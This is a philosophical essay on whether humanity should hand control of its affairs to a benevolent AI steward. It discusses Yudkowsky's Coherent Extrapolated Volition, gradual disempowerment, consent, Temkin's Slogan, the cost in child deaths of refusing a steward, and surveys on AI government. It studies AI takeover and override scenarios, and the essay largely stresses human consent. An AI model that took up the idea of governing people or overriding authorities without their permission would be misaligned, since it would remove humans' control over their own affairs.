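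A non-sentient steward has a practical advantage because it isn't a person, so people can switch it off without killing anyone or having to weigh its hopes against their own. A sentient steward might come to love its work, and then dismissing it would be cruel even if it agreed to go. A non-sentient steward would therefore be easier to remove, but people wouldn't have more say while it was in charge. One reader of *Amputation of Destiny* found a non-sentient machine in charge more frightening than a sentient one, because he thought it more likely to make mistakes.

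### Growing up at different speeds

People could also catch up with the machines by growing in intelligence at what Yudkowsky calls a "eudaimonic" rate, one that lets their lives go well. Zubon, a reader, warned that whoever grew fastest could make everyone else's efforts superfluous, so humanity might avoid creating a Mind only to be overshadowed by a former neighbour. Zubon also thought it would be odd to restrict one person's intelligence because another isn't ready for anyone so clever.

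Yudkowsky replied that people who grow too fast could live separately, or that their subjective time, the time they experience, could run more slowly. If minds run on computers, subjective time can pass at different rates for different people. Suppose Ann doubles her abilities with every year she experiences, while Ben needs ten years. If Ann's mind runs at a tenth of the speed of Ben's, both will double their abilities in ten calendar years, though Ann will have experienced only one. She can grow as fast as she likes in subjective time without leaving Ben behind, and he doesn't have to grow faster than he wants in order to keep up.

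The arithmetic works, but friendship would suffer, because a one-hour dinner for Ann would last ten hours for Ben. Another reader pointed out that differences in speed would divide society into groups that could hardly talk to one another. This reader also feared that people would alter themselves to gain an advantage, and that those who started ahead would form a permanent upper caste.

Much of the difficulty disappears if becoming more intelligent doesn't give someone the power to decide for others. Ben keeps his say in public decisions if Ann becomes a brilliant mathematician, but loses it if she takes over the government. So people need to prevent those who grow fastest from gaining control, not from growing. But Yudkowsky describes both his remedies as "singleton" solutions, meaning that a single authority with no equal would impose them. Preventing a former human from becoming a steward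 therefore seems to require a steward already, even if its only job is to keep the others in check.

### Acting on what humanity would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the makers of such an authority should tell it to work out what humanity wants, rather than give it their own list of moral principles. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, which is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says that his volition, what he would choose if he knew the facts, is to have box B.

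Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It includes only what they would then agree on, and leaves out any desires they wouldn't want the machine to count. The machine would predict these wishes and act on them. A strong and settled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel out a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent, so agreement isn't decided by simple majority.

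Yudkowsky thought the machine should need more agreement to push humanity towards a particular future than to keep it away from one. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. That would probably be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill present-day lives with them. By the time he published the paper, he had begun to doubt whether the machine's starting program should include this rule.

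The proposal is meant to leave many decisions to people. When the machine can't predict what they will decide, it should keep options open and wait. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want the machine to apply "emergency first aid" to civilisation without deciding their futures for them. He also expects it to give way to direct voting as people become wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. He concludes that humanity would never hand its destiny to an external god.

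Until people vote, however, nobody has chosen what the machine does. If a waiter correctly guesses that a woman would have ordered the fish and brings it without asking, she still hasn't chosen her meal. Yudkowsky admits that responsibility for particular decisions in this period would be hard to trace, because perhaps no human intended them. He assigns the programmers and donors responsibility for the rescue as a whole, which he calls humanity solving its own problems "on a highly abstract level".

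That description is too generous, because human values would explain what the machine did, but human choices would explain little beyond its creation. The proposal protects human authorship best when the machine intervenes least, for example by stopping a plague and then leaving the next decision to an election. Human choices would then be missing from only a short stretch of history. But if the machine can predict a coherent human wish on nearly every question, it may rarely have to wait for people to decide.

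### Choosing a steward

People could instead choose a steward by a real vote. In 1660 the Danish estates, under some pressure, made their elective monarchy hereditary, and the king soon had absolute power, which his successors kept until 1848. Danes made that decision, so they authored that part of their history. But the decision explains very little of what later kings did with their power, beyond why they had it. A Dane born in 1750 had no part even in the original decision.

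Mill explains in *On Liberty* why some choices of this kind shouldn't be binding. He thinks we should normally respect a person's voluntary choice because it is evidence that what he chooses is good for him, or at least bearable, and because people generally do best when they pursue their good in their own way. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up all his later choices, which destroys the freedom that was the reason for respecting his choice. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that he should be "free not to be free".

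People in a passenger future can still choose their homes, friends and hobbies, so they aren't slaves. Mill's argument therefore applies only to their control over public affairs, which they give up completely if the steward is permanent. Their vote reflects what they wanted at the time, but they can never act on a change of mind. The argument doesn't count against irrevocable choices such as having children or donating a kidney, which leave people free to make most of their other choices. It would also be reasonable to accept a permanent steward if the only alternative were extinction, which would leave people no choices at all. Even then, later history would not be people's own work.

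A revocable steward is easier to defend. Mill mentions the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time. A steward could likewise serve a fixed term that ends unless people renew it. This is better than only having a right to dismiss it, because the arrangement ends if people do nothing. But after several generations without practice, people might renew the steward only because nobody remembered how to govern. To keep the choice real, they would have to run some important affairs themselves throughout the term, and accept that they would run them worse than the steward would.

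In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson tried to calculate how long one generation may bind the next. He used mortality tables to estimate that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that time. On an Orbital, where people live 350 to 400 years, the same method gives a term of roughly 165 to 190 years, if people come of age at 21 and the population is steady. Madison objected that the living benefit from improvements made by the dead and may owe something in return. People who inherit an Orbital may therefore owe something for it, but that is hardly a reason to obey its Hub forever.

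Later generations might consent by staying, though David Hume ridiculed this argument in 1748, when philosophers used it to defend ordinary governments. One might as well claim, he wrote, that a man accepts a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would have to leap into the sea to leave. Leaving the Culture is easier. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people join and leave it all the time, and that the Culture itself sometimes splits. Still, someone who leaves gains no say over what happens to those who stay, and she can escape only if some place remains that no steward controls.

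A few people also cannot consent for everyone else. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky promises not to create, on his own authority, a sentient superintelligence that might decide humanity's time as the main character was over. He says this would be too much to do alone and would do too much harm. In the 2004 paper, he holds all programmers to a similar standard. They deserve no bigger vote than anyone else, and they may shut a project down before it is irrevocable but may not steer it towards the results they like. To test his own plan, he asks what advice he would give to terrorists who were writing a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid ruining the future. He would want them to distrust their present convictions and take all of humanity's wishes into account, so he thinks he must do the same.

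In reply to *What I Think, If Not Why*, Hanson argued that even a wish to give weight to everyone's wishes is still Yudkowsky's own wish, and that many people would regard an attempt to put such a machine in charge as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that a man who volunteers to divide a pie fairly isn't on the same moral level as one who grabs it all. He is right about that, but he concedes elsewhere that the decision to hand decisions to humanity "is still a decision". The others may have wanted to be asked before he divided the pie, and building a machine that acts fairly likewise requires permission.

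### Drifting into dependence

There might never be a decision to put to a vote. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any machine seizing power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they have needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so people can influence them through strikes, boycotts and votes. If AI does more of the work, these institutions can keep functioning while depending less on what people want. This loss of control can then spread from one area to another, for example when companies that no longer need many employees use their wealth to influence the law.

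Competition makes the process hard to stop. A firm that keeps human managers on principle may go bankrupt, and a government that insists on human officials may fall behind its rivals. Each step can be sensible for the people who take it, even if nobody would have chosen the result. The process also doesn't select for kindness, so people who drifted into dependence could easily end up with something worse than the Minds.

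Human choices would explain this drift, at least at first, but only in the loose sense that English speakers have made English. Nobody would have consented to where it led, whereas the Danish estates could at least argue about the king's powers before he received them. Unlike an irrevocable vote, a drift gives people many chances to turn back if they notice in time. But by the end, they may have no labor or taxes left to withhold.

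Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was sceptical when the paper appeared on LessWrong. He doubted that such a failure was plausible if developers could easily make each AI do what its user intended, and he worried more about small groups of people using AI to seize power. One reason to agree with him is that people with loyal and very capable advisers could ask where events were heading and act before it was too late. Such advice would certainly help people who hadn't seen the danger, but it would do less for those who saw it and would lose out by stopping first. Fishing captains may all know that the cod are running out, yet each keeps fishing because the others will take whatever he leaves. The captains need their advisers to help them reach an agreement that binds them all, and they would still have to decide to sign it.

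## What a loss that makes no life worse is worth

People who would rather make their own decisions than let a steward make better ones have to say what they would lose by handing those decisions over. The strongest reply to them is that a loss has to be a loss to someone. If every citizen of the Culture has a long, free and happy life, it is hard to name anyone who has lost anything.

Philosophers make this reply precise in two ways. One is welfarism, the view that how good an outcome is depends only on how well individual lives go. The other is the principle that one situation can't be worse than another if it is worse for no one. The American philosopher Larry Temkin calls this the Slogan in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. He thinks people who rely on it usually mean something stronger, that a situation can't be worse *in any respect* unless it is worse for someone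 in some respect. On that reading, even a person who welcomed the Minds couldn't add that something of value had been lost.

### The levelling-down dispute

Temkin is defending equality against the well-known levelling-down objection. If half the people in a world are blind, blinding the other half would make that world more equal but help nobody. Anyone who values equality for its own sake seems forced to call this an improvement in one respect, and most people find that abominable. Temkin believes the objection gets much of its force from the Slogan.

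The destiny objection is open to the same attack. Suppose a steward has doubled everyone's lifespan, and people would lose the extra years if they dismissed it. Someone who values authorship for its own sake must say that dismissing it would be better in one respect, even though everyone would die sooner. Temkin accepts the parallel conclusion about equality. He thinks a world where half the people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is, but he wouldn't blind anybody, because equality isn't all that matters. A defender of authorship can say the same about dismissing the steward, but only if the Slogan is false.

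One of Temkin's counterexamples comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. A generation can have children now and use up its resources, or wait a few years to have children and conserve its resources. If it waits, different children will be born, from different eggs and sperm. The children of the wasteful policy can't complain that it harmed them, since they wouldn't otherwise exist, and their parents enjoyed it. The wasteful policy is worse for nobody, yet most people think it is the worse choice.

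This case should trouble people who use the Slogan to defend stewards. A steward's takeover of world affairs would soon change who met whom, and within a century or two everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have been born. If being born isn't itself a benefit, the steward hasn't made any of these people better off than they would have been. The Slogan therefore rules out counting their long and healthy lives in the steward's favor, for the same reason it rules out the objector's complaint.

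A defender of stewards can avoid this result with a wider principle, which compares how well people fare in each outcome, whoever they are. In *Egalitarianism Defended*, Temkin (2003) agrees that the wider principle deals with Parfit's case, but says it fails in another, where the worst murderers have a better afterlife than the saints. The saints fare as well as they would have if the murderers had got what they deserved, so nobody is worse off, yet Temkin thinks the outcome is worse because it is unjust.

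The philosopher John Broome answers that injustice is bad for the saints who suffer it. Temkin replies that the saints might live in a separate heaven and never hear about the murderers, or might know about them and be pleased for them. He also describes an afterlife that contains only sinners, all of whom fare better than saints deserve to. If this is unjust, the injustice can hardly be bad for the sinners. Broome sees no injustice in this case because he thinks desert concerns only how people fare compared with one another.

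These examples won't persuade readers who doubt that anyone deserves to suffer. Temkin has another example that doesn't involve desert. In it, a few people stumble on berries that make them immortal, while everyone else dies as before. The berries make nobody worse off, but a child could reasonably complain that it's unfair that she has to die when her friend Katie doesn't. Temkin doesn't conclude that nobody should have the berries, and says he is glad not to face the choice.

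He also reports an argument by the Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson that many people already reject the thinking behind the Slogan. They believe that giving a benefit to someone badly off does more good than giving an equal benefit to someone well off. The extra good can't be part of the benefit to either person, because the two benefits are the same size.

A reply to Temkin on the commentary site Mises Wire points out that even if the Slogan is false, it doesn't follow that equality is good. The same is true of authorship. If an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, losing authorship might make it worse, but so might any arbitrary difference, so we still need a reason to think authorship matters. Temkin offers some help. He argues that people are a source of values as well as the objects of moral concern, and he asks why we should care only about how well they fare and not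 also about whether they have acted freely. Authorship is about what people have done, so it is at least the right sort of thing to matter.

### A loss within each life

An objector could accept the Slogan and say that a passenger future is worse for each person who lives in it. Many Swiss women had good lives before they won the vote in national elections in 1971, but those lives still seem to have lacked something. Part of their complaint was that men could vote and they couldn't, and that part wouldn't apply under a steward that excluded all humans equally. But taking the vote away from men too would not have given the women what they wanted.

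Whether this works for people who don't feel the loss depends on what makes a life go well. If only experiences count, contented citizens have lost nothing, though people's reluctance to enter the experience machine is some evidence against that view. If getting what one wants also counts, the loss harms people who want humanity to govern itself, but most of the Culture's citizens may not want that. If some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, everyone in a passenger future could be missing something.

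Marc Ramsay (2005), who defends the Slogan against Temkin, argues that freedom and autonomy can be understood as good for the people who have them, but equality can't. Authorship seems closer to freedom. Temkin allows that freedom may be valuable only because it is good for people. But he warns that if defenders of the Slogan can add any ideal to the list of things that are good for people, the Slogan no longer rules anything out.

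Recent work on AI gives some support to the idea that losing control makes lives worse, but mostly when the control is over private life. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) finds that well-being depends heavily on whether people decide for themselves if they work, and warns against futures in which they become dependent on a system. The Culture leaves that choice to each citizen. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines people as "happy slaves" of a machine that decides what they eat, whom they date and how they vote, and argues that their lives would lose any coherent meaning. Under a steward that decided only questions of war and government, people would still choose what they eat and whom they date.

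An objector who puts the loss within each life can no longer claim that every life in a passenger future goes well in every respect, only that each goes well on the whole. She also has to accept that gains in the same life can make up for the loss. A woman who gave up her small part in history for three hundred extra healthy years might reasonably think the exchange had left her better off.

### A loss to humanity as a group

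The objector might instead say that humanity is worse off, even if no human being is. She must then hold that a group can fare badly while all its members fare well. That is harder to believe of humanity than of a more tightly organised group. It also has an ugly consequence. If humanity's good counts separately from people's good, it could sometimes be right to make people worse off for humanity's sake, much as governments have often asked people to make sacrifices for the nation.

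The interests of humanity as a species may not support the objection either. If a species can have interests, survival is presumably one of them, and a steward that prevented extinction would serve that interest very well. The objector would need to show that humanity's interest in governing itself is at least as strong, without appealing to the value of self-government to any particular person.

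### A loss in history itself

The third possibility is that a passenger future is a worse history, although it isn't worse for any person or group. This requires that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, as the English philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903). In his example, a beautiful object that nobody sees has little value, and so does mere consciousness, but someone's appreciation of the object can have great value. Moore called such wholes organic unities.

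Suppose people make one history for themselves and stewards direct another. Each contains a trillion lives, and every life in one is exactly as good as a corresponding life in the other, so the lives add up to the same total value. Moore's principle allows the history that people made to be the better whole, but it also allows the opposite. Someone might think it a better history if a quarrelsome species built something kinder than itself and then handed over control. Moore's principle can't settle which view is right, so the objector needs a separate reason to think that a history is better as a whole when people make it themselves.

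She also has to accept that history would be worse even if nobody ever minded. This is awkward for Yudkowsky, who thinks the future can be judged only by human preferences. He could say that people alive today prefer a history made by humans, but they may have to give up some of that preference if everyone born later would be glad of a steward. Since nobody suffers a purely impersonal loss, nobody can complain of it. People might still regret it, as we might regret the destruction of a painting no one would ever have seen, but few would let a child die to save the painting.

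The most plausible of these views is that each person loses something by having no part in a shared history, since it doesn't require humanity to have a welfare of its own. There may also be an impersonal loss, but it is harder to establish and gives people less reason to make sacrifices.

### Whether present lives depend on later ones

The loss might also fall on people who die before any steward arrives. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to suppose that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also considers a world where everyone has become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, so that humanity will die out without anyone dying early. By the "afterlife" he means that other people live on after one's own death.

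Scheffler thinks most of us would be horrified, and many of our activities would come to seem pointless. A cancer researcher whose work might take fifty years to produce a cure would have little reason to continue. Reformers, builders and perhaps novelists would have similar doubts. He concludes that much of what we do matters to us only because we take for granted that others will live after us. He argues that in some ways the survival of strangers not yet born matters more to us than our own, since we live with purpose even though we know we will die.

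Scheffler's evidence is a conjecture about how people would react, and people might adapt better than he expects. Harry Frankfurt replied in the same book that many things would keep their value. For example, a person in pain would still want relief the day before the asteroid came.

Even if Scheffler is right, a passenger future would provide most of what he says we need. The novelist would still have readers, and a man who planted an oak could expect people to sit under it. The disease that the cancer researcher studies would be cured, though by somebody else, which can happen to any researcher. All of them need later people to exist and do well, and the steward would ensure that.

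Some work also depends on successors who make decisions. The drafters of a constitution hope that people will use it to govern themselves, and a campaigner for an elected parliament hopes that later voters will choose its members. If a steward abolished the parliament in 2100, the campaigner's work in 2026 could matter less, even if the steward was kind to her great-grandchildren. So a passenger future could take something from people living now, mainly those with projects like these. But extinction would take that and nearly everything else, so Scheffler's argument gives people a much stronger reason to want humanity to survive than to want it to stay in charge.

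### What authorship is worth in lives

People who agree that authorship is valuable can still disagree about how much it should count when a steward could save lives. It might be a veto, so that people should refuse any steward that would end it. It might be one value among others, which enough saved lives can outweigh. Or it might be a tie-breaker that matters only when two futures are equally good for the people in them.

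Yudkowsky's comparison of futures with and without Minds can't help us choose between these rules, since all three favour the future without Minds when people fare equally well in both. The rules lead to different choices only when refusing a steward would leave people worse off.

The deaths of young children are one example. According to the latest official United Nations estimates, in UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), about 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024. Suppose a steward would end these deaths at once but would govern permanently, while people without its help would end them in T years. If 4.9 million children died every year until then, refusing the steward would result in 4.9 million × T more deaths. The table shows how many deaths each rule would allow in order to preserve authorship. It includes two versions of the middle rule,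 because that rule can't be applied until somebody decides how many lives authorship is worth.

| How authorship counts | T = 1 year | T = 10 years | T = 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a veto | 4.9 million | 49 million | 245 million |
| As one value, worth 100 million lives | 4.9 million | 49 million | 0 |
| As one value, worth 10 million lives | 4.9 million | 0 | 0 |
| As a tie-breaker | 0 | 0 | 0 |

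A zero means that someone following the rule would accept the steward. Someone who values authorship at 10 million lives would wait about two years for people to solve the problem themselves, and someone who values it at 100 million would wait about twenty. If deaths fell steadily to zero instead of continuing at the present rate, half as many people would die during the wait, but none of the zeros would change.

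The veto is very hard to defend when 245 million lives are at stake. Temkin makes the same point about Kant's view that we should do justice though the heavens fall. Hardly anyone would refuse to imprison an innocent man for five minutes if that would save a million people. A ban on *imposing* a steward without permission is more reasonable, but it doesn't apply once people have agreed.

The tie-breaker, by contrast, gives self-government too little weight. Under it, we would have to let a steward direct all later history if that spared one person a headache. Few people would tell a colony to remain under foreign rule because its hospitals would be slightly worse for a year after independence. If most people are right about this, self-government is worth some loss of welfare, and probably some risk to life.

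A rough way to value authorship is to ask what risk of death people would accept to keep their part in history. If each of the 8.2 billion people now alive would accept a 1-in-100,000 risk, authorship is worth about 82,000 lives to them. At the present rate, that many young children die in about six days. If a hundred later generations of the same size valued it equally, the total would be about 8.2 million lives, or some twenty months of child deaths. The 1-in-100,000 figure is invented, and a reader who would accept ten times the risk can multiply the results by ten. But for authorship to be worth 100 million lives to the people now alive, each of them would have to accept a risk of about 1 in 82, and few would do that for a share in public affairs that most of them barely use.

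These figures also depend on how quickly people could manage without help. *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled* (Parrou and Kraus, 2026) reports that more than two in five newborns died before the age of five in 1800, nearly one in four in 1950, one in 11 in 1990 and one in 27 in 2024. People made this great progress without a steward. But if the death rate kept falling at its average pace since 1990, about one child in a hundred would still die before the age of five fifty years from now. UN IGME projects 27.3 million deaths from 2025 to 2030, only about 7 per cent fewer than if 4.9 million children died every year. Ten years therefore looks very optimistic, and even fifty may be too few.

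The example also assumes that people must accept a steward's rule to get its help. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) says that proven, low-cost measures and good health care could prevent most of these deaths. A steward might therefore supply vaccines, malaria treatment and midwives while parliaments continue to govern. If so, people don't have to choose between saving the children and keeping their own authorship, and a steward that insisted on governing in return for its help would not be very benevolent.

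But ending these deaths takes more than medicine. Wars close clinics, and governments decide how much to spend on other people's children. Reuters' *UN* (2026), a news report on the estimates, reports that global development aid for health fell by just under 27 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Ending the deaths at once might require a steward to overrule some of those decisions. People who want humans to keep control of history should admit that some of these children die because of how humans have used that control.

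### Who pays, and who may agree to pay

The children who would die during the wait are unevenly spread across the world. According to allAfrica's *Progress in Reducing Child Deaths Slows*, sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 58 per cent of deaths under five in 2024 and Southern Asia for 25 per cent. That is about 2.8 million and 1.2 million children. Parrou and Kraus calculate that a boy born in Chad is 39 times as likely to die before age five as a boy born in Norway. Nearly half of the children who die are less than a month old.

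A newborn can't agree to anything. Parents may accept some risks for a child, such as those of an operation, but normally because they expect the child to benefit. A baby who dies of pneumonia gets no benefit from humanity's independence. Many adults have volunteered to risk their own lives for self-government, and most people admire them for it. But that doesn't entitle a philosopher in Oslo to accept a high risk for a baby in N'Djamena, especially when the philosopher will live to enjoy the independence and already has more influence over history.

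Perhaps the people of Chad could accept the risk of waiting together, as people fighting for independence have accepted risks to their families. Their agreement would matter far more than anyone else's because they would bear most of the harm. But a majority can't sacrifice a child's life for any goal it likes, so their agreement might justify a short wait but hardly one of fifty years. Anyone who gives extra weight to helping the worst off will want an even shorter wait. People could accept a steward to save these children and still be right to mourn what they had given up, much as Lederman would mourn the loss of needed work in a world that was better overall.

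### What people say about being ruled by AI

No survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked people about a steward they knew to be benevolent, but one comes fairly close. In the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project questioned 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy. Even on the assumption that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence. Only 3.7 per cent said they would most like their community to make decisions by having an AI decide for them, while 49.7 per cent chose an AI that would help them understand the issues while they decided.

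Only 8.4 per cent of these people wanted another human to decide for them, and 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. Some of them evidently think that AI would govern better and still don't want it to, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on that preference. But some may simply have doubted that an accurate machine would also be kind and use its power well.

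Answers also vary a good deal between surveys. CIP's *Democracy and AI*, a review of its dialogues, reports that 58 per cent of respondents think AI could make better decisions than their *local* elected representatives, while Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, reports 37 per cent for government representatives. In the review, 28 per cent also agreed that an AI should override rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

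Young Americans seem more willing. In a poll published in December 2025, Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, asked likely voters aged 18 to 39 about a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI control most public policy. They asked voters to suppose that AI continues to improve (Washington Times, 2025). Support was 41 per cent, and according to Rasmussen Reports, 49 per cent were opposed and 10 per cent unsure. Opponents were also firmer, with 35 per cent strongly against and 21 per cent strongly in favour. Support for letting an AI determine people's rights was lower, at 36 per cent, with 56 per cent opposed. Many of these voters distrust the lawmakers the AI would replace, so some of the support may be a protest.

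Two experiments suggest what might change such opinions. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) gave people in Britain descriptions of government tasks that officials handled alone or with the help of AI. Describing the benefits of AI in routine work raised trust in government, but the paper suggests that even useful AI can make people feel less in control. People could therefore trust a steward and still feel that they had lost something. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 workers received tasks from either a human manager or an "AI boss", chosen at random. Weeks later, the experience had made little difference to their views on AI in public policy, but factual information about the technology could shift opinion considerably.

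All these people live under human governments, so attachment to the status quo may explain some of their reluctance. Their answers are better evidence of whether they would consent to an AI government now than of what authorship is worth. The sample is also poorly suited to settling whether children should go on dying while humanity solves its own problems. CIP recruited its participants online, from people with reliable internet access, and they were mostly young and urban, so few are likely to be parents in places like rural Chad, where many children die.
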